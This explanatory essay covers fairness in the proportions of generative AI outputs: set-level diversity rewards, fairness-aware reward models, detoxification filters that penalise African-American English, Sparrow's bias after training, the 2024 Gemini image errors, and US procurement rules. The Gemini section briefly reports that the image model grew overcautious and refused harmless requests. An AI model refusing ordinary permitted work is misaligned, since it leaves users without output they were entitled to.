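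Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a whole set of pictures for the groups that appear in it. If there are D groups, q_d is the probability that a picture shows group d, and the set contains k independent pictures, the expected number of groups in the set is:

G = Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

Each term is the probability that at least one picture shows that group. With only one picture in a set, G is always 1, because any picture shows exactly one group. With sets of two pictures and two genders, the share of women makes a difference:

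| Share of women | Expected number of genders, one picture | Expected number of genders, two pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 |

Onoda and colleagues prove that when all groups have equal weight, equal shares are the only maximum for any set of more than one item. Unequal weights can set a different target. With two genders and sets of two pictures, weights of 0.22 for women and 0.78 for men move the maximum to 22% women, which would match the US workforce figure for surgeons used earlier.

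The program divides the reward among the pictures by working out how much the set would lose without each one. If a set has one picture of a woman and nine of men, the picture of the woman gets credit for representing women, but no picture of a man gets credit for representing men, because removing it would still leave eight others.

In one test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover seven kinds of colour, such as red, blue and bright grey, across 12 pictures generated from the same prompt. The original model scored 0.236 for coverage. It scored 0.227 after training with rewards for single pictures and 0.370 after training with rewards for sets of pictures.

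They then trained image models to balance perceived race and gender, and measured the results with a Fairness Score from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal shares. The score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev, depending on which software labeled the images. Scores for image quality and for how well images matched their prompts stayed about as high as before.

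The score pools the pictures from all prompts, so opposite skews, such as male doctors and female nurses, can cancel out. The researchers also report how many groups appear within each batch, which would reveal this. The training labels came from CLIP, which Luo and colleagues found unreliable for race. But two of the three programs that scored the results were not used in training, so the improvement doesn't just reflect CLIP's errors.

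A developer can also leave the model unchanged and steer each batch while the model is generating it. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The method in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) adjusts all the pictures in a batch during these steps so that together they approach the target proportions. This avoids retraining but adds computation to every batch. About six to twelve rounds of adjustment are usually enough. Small batches give worse results because they give a poor estimate of the proportions, so the method is better suited to someone who wants hundreds of pictures than to users who each ask for one.

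### Fairness in the reward model

For chatbots, the reward often comes from a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. If it predicts those choices better for some groups than for others, the chatbot trained with it may inherit the difference. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) try to correct the reward model before using it to train another model.

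Their simplest criterion, demographic parity, compares how confident the reward model is in the answer that people preferred. Let q_i be its average confidence for group i. The criterion requires any two groups to be within a chosen distance γ:

|q_i − q_j| ≤ γ

During training, a program adds a penalty when the gap is too wide and raises it if the gap persists. One alternative criterion compares groups separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and another compares groups among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as age. Like the min-max training for equal quality, all three criteria concern results for groups, but none sets how often a group should appear in the chatbot's answers.

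Choi and colleagues tested the reward models on BBQ by having them choose among the possible answers. On questions with missing information, the bias score for Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.73 to 6.81 under demographic parity, and accuracy hardly changed. At best, the scores for two other small models fell from 11.91 to 9.01 and from 11.44 to 8.04.

In a second test, a language model generated ten responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. With the most effective criterion, this cut Gemma's average toxicity by about 81%, but cut that of the other two models by less than 10%. Generating ten responses for every one a user sees also takes much more computation, and the training data must include demographic information, which many developers don't have.

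Neither test measured the proportions in open-ended text, where models that do well on BBQ can still produce stereotypes. The researchers prove that a chatbot trained with their reward will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error, but this doesn't guarantee balance. If a reward model gives the same scores to biographies of men and women, training multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so a chatbot that wrote about women 10% of the time before training would still do so afterward.

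## When correcting one kind of harm causes the other

A control on single outputs can leave an existing skew across many outputs in place, and it creates a new one if it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Conversely, a developer who corrects the proportions across many outputs may make some individual outputs wrong.

### A filter with unequal errors

Suppose a model writes 500 harmless texts about group A and 500 about group B. A toxicity filter wrongly removes 10% of the texts about A and 2% of those about B. That leaves 450 and 490, so the even split becomes about 48 to 52. If a and b are the filter's error rates for the two groups, it multiplies the ratio of A to B by:

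(1 − a) / (1 − b)

Here the result is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. The shift is small, but it compounds when filtering is repeated. If the developer filters the training data and then the outputs, and the model copies the proportions in its data, A's share falls to about 46%. A stricter filter that wrongly removed 50% of the texts about A and 10% of those about B would cut A's share to 36% in one pass.

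The texts that pass the filter are all harmless, so reading them doesn't reveal the problem. The filter's overall error rate of 6% doesn't reveal it either, so the developer has to compare the error rates for each group. As with other gaps between groups, the developer could close this one the wrong way, by deleting 40 more harmless texts about B.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces such unequal errors to two causes. The people who label comments for training a classifier often don't know African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of these groups often appear in toxic comments. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 30 of the toxic ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Then 40% of the comments with the word are toxic, compared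 with 10% of all comments. A classifier can improve its predictions by treating the word as evidence of toxicity, but it will then wrongly flag some of the 45 harmless comments.

### Less toxicity, worse African-American English

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 Medium less toxic. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words during writing, and one generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. To measure the side effects, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text:

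Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model did about as well as if it had chosen among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

A steering method called PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

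The researchers also tested versions of the first set of tweets in African-American English. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on these versions as on the first set, and the ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of the other steering method, GeDi. This is an extreme case, because strong settings of GeDi ruin a model's predictions generally, and perplexity was nearly infinite at its default strength.

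Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect, with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually made the writing worse, and more so when the tweet was in African-American English. The workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often in that dialect as in the other. Users of African-American English might therefore have had to change dialect to get decent results, which is a failure of capability fairness.

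In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages after removing those that the Perspective API scored above a chosen toxicity threshold. The strictest version kept 22% of the pages. Among non-toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 17%, and adding a filter on the outputs reduced it to 1%.

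But the filtered model was worse at predicting text, especially text about some groups. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 (loss is the logarithm of perplexity). Filtering increased both losses, but the loss for actresses increased more. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. So filtering didn't only magnify existing weaknesses, though it did for African-American English, which made up just 0.07% of the original pages and which the model already predicted badly.

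After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs that still scored as toxic contained the word "gay". People who read the highest-scoring outputs from strongly filtered models judged most of them harmless. A developer who kept trying to lower the score would have removed more and more harmless text.

The classifier also exaggerated the difference between dialects in what the model wrote. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in each dialect as prompts and compared automatic scores with human ratings:

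| | African-American English | White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, before filtering | 72% | 59% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, after filtering | 22% | 14% |
| Average human toxicity rating (0–1), before filtering | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human toxicity rating (0–1), after filtering | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings cover only 100 outputs for each model and dialect, so the small differences between dialects could be due to chance. The ratings do suggest that filtering made the outputs less toxic for both groups of users. Filtering also made the model's predictions worse.

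### A large skew with hardly any loss

Loss and perplexity can reveal this kind of damage, but they can't rule it out. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Let p(x) be the model's original probability of producing text x, and Z the overall share of texts that the filter accepts. With the filter, the probability becomes:

p′(x) = p(x) · accept(x) / Z ≥ ε · p(x)

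The inequality holds because accept(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the limit that Welbl and colleagues prove:

Increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

Suppose a model writes equally often about men and women, and a biased filter accepts every text about men but only one in ten about women. The share of texts about women falls from 50% to 9%, but if each text has 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 2.3 / 100, or 0.023. By comparison, the strictest data filtering in the study raised loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic pages. An auditor who looked only at loss would therefore conclude that the biased filter was almost harmless, even though counting the outputs would immediately reveal the problem.

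### Sparrow's missing "I don't know"

DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train its chatbot Sparrow to follow a set of rules, including a ban on stereotypes. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports that some of Sparrow's biases grew after this training.

In one test, Winogender, the model reads sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car" and has to identify who "she" is. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits a stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against one. After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On BBQ questions with missing information, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of the 11 categories. On the harder sentences of a third test, Winobias, the gap in accuracy stayed at about 36 percentage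 points.

The trained model was less likely to answer "I don't know" to the BBQ questions with missing information, and its accuracy on them fell from 87% to 65%. The score for them is:

Bias score = (share of questions the model guesses at) × (stereotyped guesses − other guesses) / (all guesses)

This makes it possible to estimate how the answers changed, at least roughly, since the published figures are averages over several categories:

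| Per 1,000 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 870 | 650 |
| Guesses that fit a stereotype | 90 | 225 |
| Guesses that go against one | 40 | 125 |
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On this estimate, the share of guesses that fit a stereotype fell from 69% to 64%, but the score doubled because the model guessed much more often. The researchers also consider the drop in "I don't know" answers a major reason for the increase. That drop can't explain the smaller rise on Winogender, where the model has to choose one of two people.

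These results don't prove that the rules against harm made Sparrow more biased. The same training also rewarded answers that people preferred, and one rule required the model to address the user's queries. Those parts of the training seem a likelier reason for a model to stop answering "I don't know." The test also differed from ordinary use, because the researchers put five worked examples before each BBQ question. They added the examples because the earlier model had answered "I don't know" to every question without them.

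Recent models score nearly perfectly on BBQ, so they have largely overcome this weakness. Sparrow is still a useful case because its developers looked for a side effect that their rules couldn't have revealed.

### Fair statements and biased associations

Later researchers have compared explicit bias, what a model openly says about groups, with implicit bias, what it associates with them. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examines two versions of Llama 3 70B that differ only in alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless. Alignment cut the measure of explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but significantly increased implicit bias, measured by how often the model paired "black" rather than "white" with negative words.

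An unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time. Implicit bias in this sense is distributional because either choice is acceptable in a single output, and only the proportion across many outputs shows a preference.

The researchers suggest that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colors when the context was ambiguous, so its training about race had no effect. When they used names associated with Black and white people, the aligned model gave the negative words to Black people only 38.5% of the time. The result is less alarming in that the bias didn't appear when race was unmistakable, but it also depends heavily on how a tester words the question.

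Another study, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), followed two small Llama 3.2 models during alignment. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. The two studies are better evidence that alignment can leave implicit bias in place than that it makes implicit bias worse. Word-association tests are also far from ordinary use, and the earlier comparison of "trick tests" with realistic tasks is a reason not to assume that they predict how models behave in ordinary use. But StereoTales found a similar gap in ordinary-looking stories, where models wrote associations that they rated as harmful.

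### The Gemini pictures

The best-known case of the opposite problem occurred in February 2024, when Google's Gemini app generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users were also angry that it apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

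In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He reasoned that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model also became too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not intended it to refuse to depict any particular group.

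Google was concerned with the pattern across many pictures, but the resulting errors were visible in single ones. A viewer who knows the prompt and some history can see that a picture of a Black Nazi soldier is wrong without comparing it with other pictures. The pictures could also offend people, since they put members of a persecuted group in the uniform of a regime that considered them inferior.

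An audit of overall proportions could easily have missed these errors. Suppose 1% of requests name a historical setting where only one ethnicity would be accurate, and the model shows a different one in half of those pictures. Only one picture in 200 would then be wrong, which would hardly change the overall proportions, even though a million pictures would include 5,000 such errors. If the model's other pictures show too few Black people, errors that add Black people would even improve the overall proportions.

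### How hidden prompt rewriting works

Raghavan attributes the mistakes to tuning but doesn't describe the tuning in detail. One way to add variety without retraining an image model is prompt rewriting, in which a program changes the user's request before the model receives it. When the user types "a doctor", the program adds a randomly chosen description, such as "a woman" or "a South Asian man". Users who see only the picture don't know that their request has changed.

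Let w be the probability that the program adds "woman", and suppose it adds "man" the rest of the time. If f_w and f_m are the shares of pictures that show a woman after each addition, the overall share of women is:

Share of women = w · f_w + (1 − w) · f_m

If the image model always follows the added word, f_w is 1, f_m is 0 and the share is w, however skewed the model was on the original prompt. This is an advantage over a fixed reward for pictures of women, whose right strength depends on the prompt. The program also doesn't have to count earlier outputs, because choosing the word at random for each request produces the right proportions in the long run.

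The weakness is that the program imposes the same proportions on every prompt unless it can tell that they don't apply. "A doctor" leaves gender and ethnicity open, so any choice fits the request. "A German soldier in 1943" leaves much less open, but it contains no word for ethnicity, so a program that looks only for words such as "white" or "woman" would treat both prompts alike. Raghavan's example of a request that the app should follow exactly, "a white veterinarian with a dog", is easier to recognise because the user states the ethnicity.

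Some settings limit who can plausibly appear without limiting it to one group. In London in 1890, nearly all doctors were men, but a few women had qualified. One picture of a woman doctor there would be accurate, but a collection in which half the doctors were women would misrepresent the profession. A check that rejected impossible pictures would therefore stop the Viking errors but not this one. The system needs a different target for this prompt, and someone has to choose the reference distribution on which to base it.

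Published audits of newer image models report what the models produce but not the methods used to produce it. The results suggest that developers have not settled on variety as the default. In Balestri's audit of a later Google model, for example, the software labeled none of the people in the images as Black or Asian. Because the audit tested a different model from the one that made the 2024 pictures, it can't show whether Google deliberately dropped its earlier aim.

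### Should developers adjust proportions at all?

The best argument against adjustment is that no proportion is neutral, so a developer who chooses one is making a political judgment for millions of people. For example, a user who asks for a picture of a doctor gets the company's view of what medicine should look like without requesting it. Hidden prompt rewriting makes this worse because users can't see the judgment or reject it. These objections would apply even if Gemini had made no mistakes.

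Supporters can reply that an unadjusted model isn't neutral either. Its proportions depend on what data the developer collected, how it trained the model and how the system picks outputs. When a user asks for "a doctor", the model has to draw somebody, and nothing in the request makes one gender correct. Unadjusted proportions can also be inaccurate. In the comparison with real hospitals described earlier, DALL-E drew every chief executive as a man, although 27% of the real ones were women. A developer who wanted to match reality would have to adjust the model.

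The two sides therefore disagree less about Vikings than about prompts that leave a characteristic open. Concern for accuracy is a reason not to add variety for a Viking, may be a reason to add some for a hospital chief executive, and doesn't settle the question for an imaginary doctor in a story. A developer could address much of the separate complaint about secrecy by disclosing the adjustment and letting users turn it off.

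The US government mostly opposes adjustment, at least in the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the White House AI adviser David Sacks had said the order mainly targeted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

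The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users want facts and that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

These principles don't clearly settle the case of the hospital chief executives. Raising the share of women in the pictures from zero to 27% would change the representation of the sexes, which the order criticises, but it would also make the pictures more accurate, which the order requires. A developer that published its method and its target could argue that the adjustment was factual, or at least visible to the user.

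The budget office's later memo to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but softens some of the language by leaving out the words "such as DEI". It tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools too, where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

In October 2026, two federal agencies treated the "unbiased AI principles" differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, removed most references to the principles from its standard AI clause, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately. The Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave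 them contract language for enforcing the principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Some of these rules help agencies detect only errors in single outputs. Vought's memo requires agencies to let staff report outputs that violate the principles. An employee can report a story with a Black Founding Father, but has no reason to report one just because the doctor in it is a man. Agencies may also ask a vendor for the results of bias tests, including tests that compare pairs of prompts, which can reveal a pattern across outputs. In the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration's clause gives the government the right to run its own automated tests for bias, so officials could generate a thousand stories and count how many of the doctors are men.
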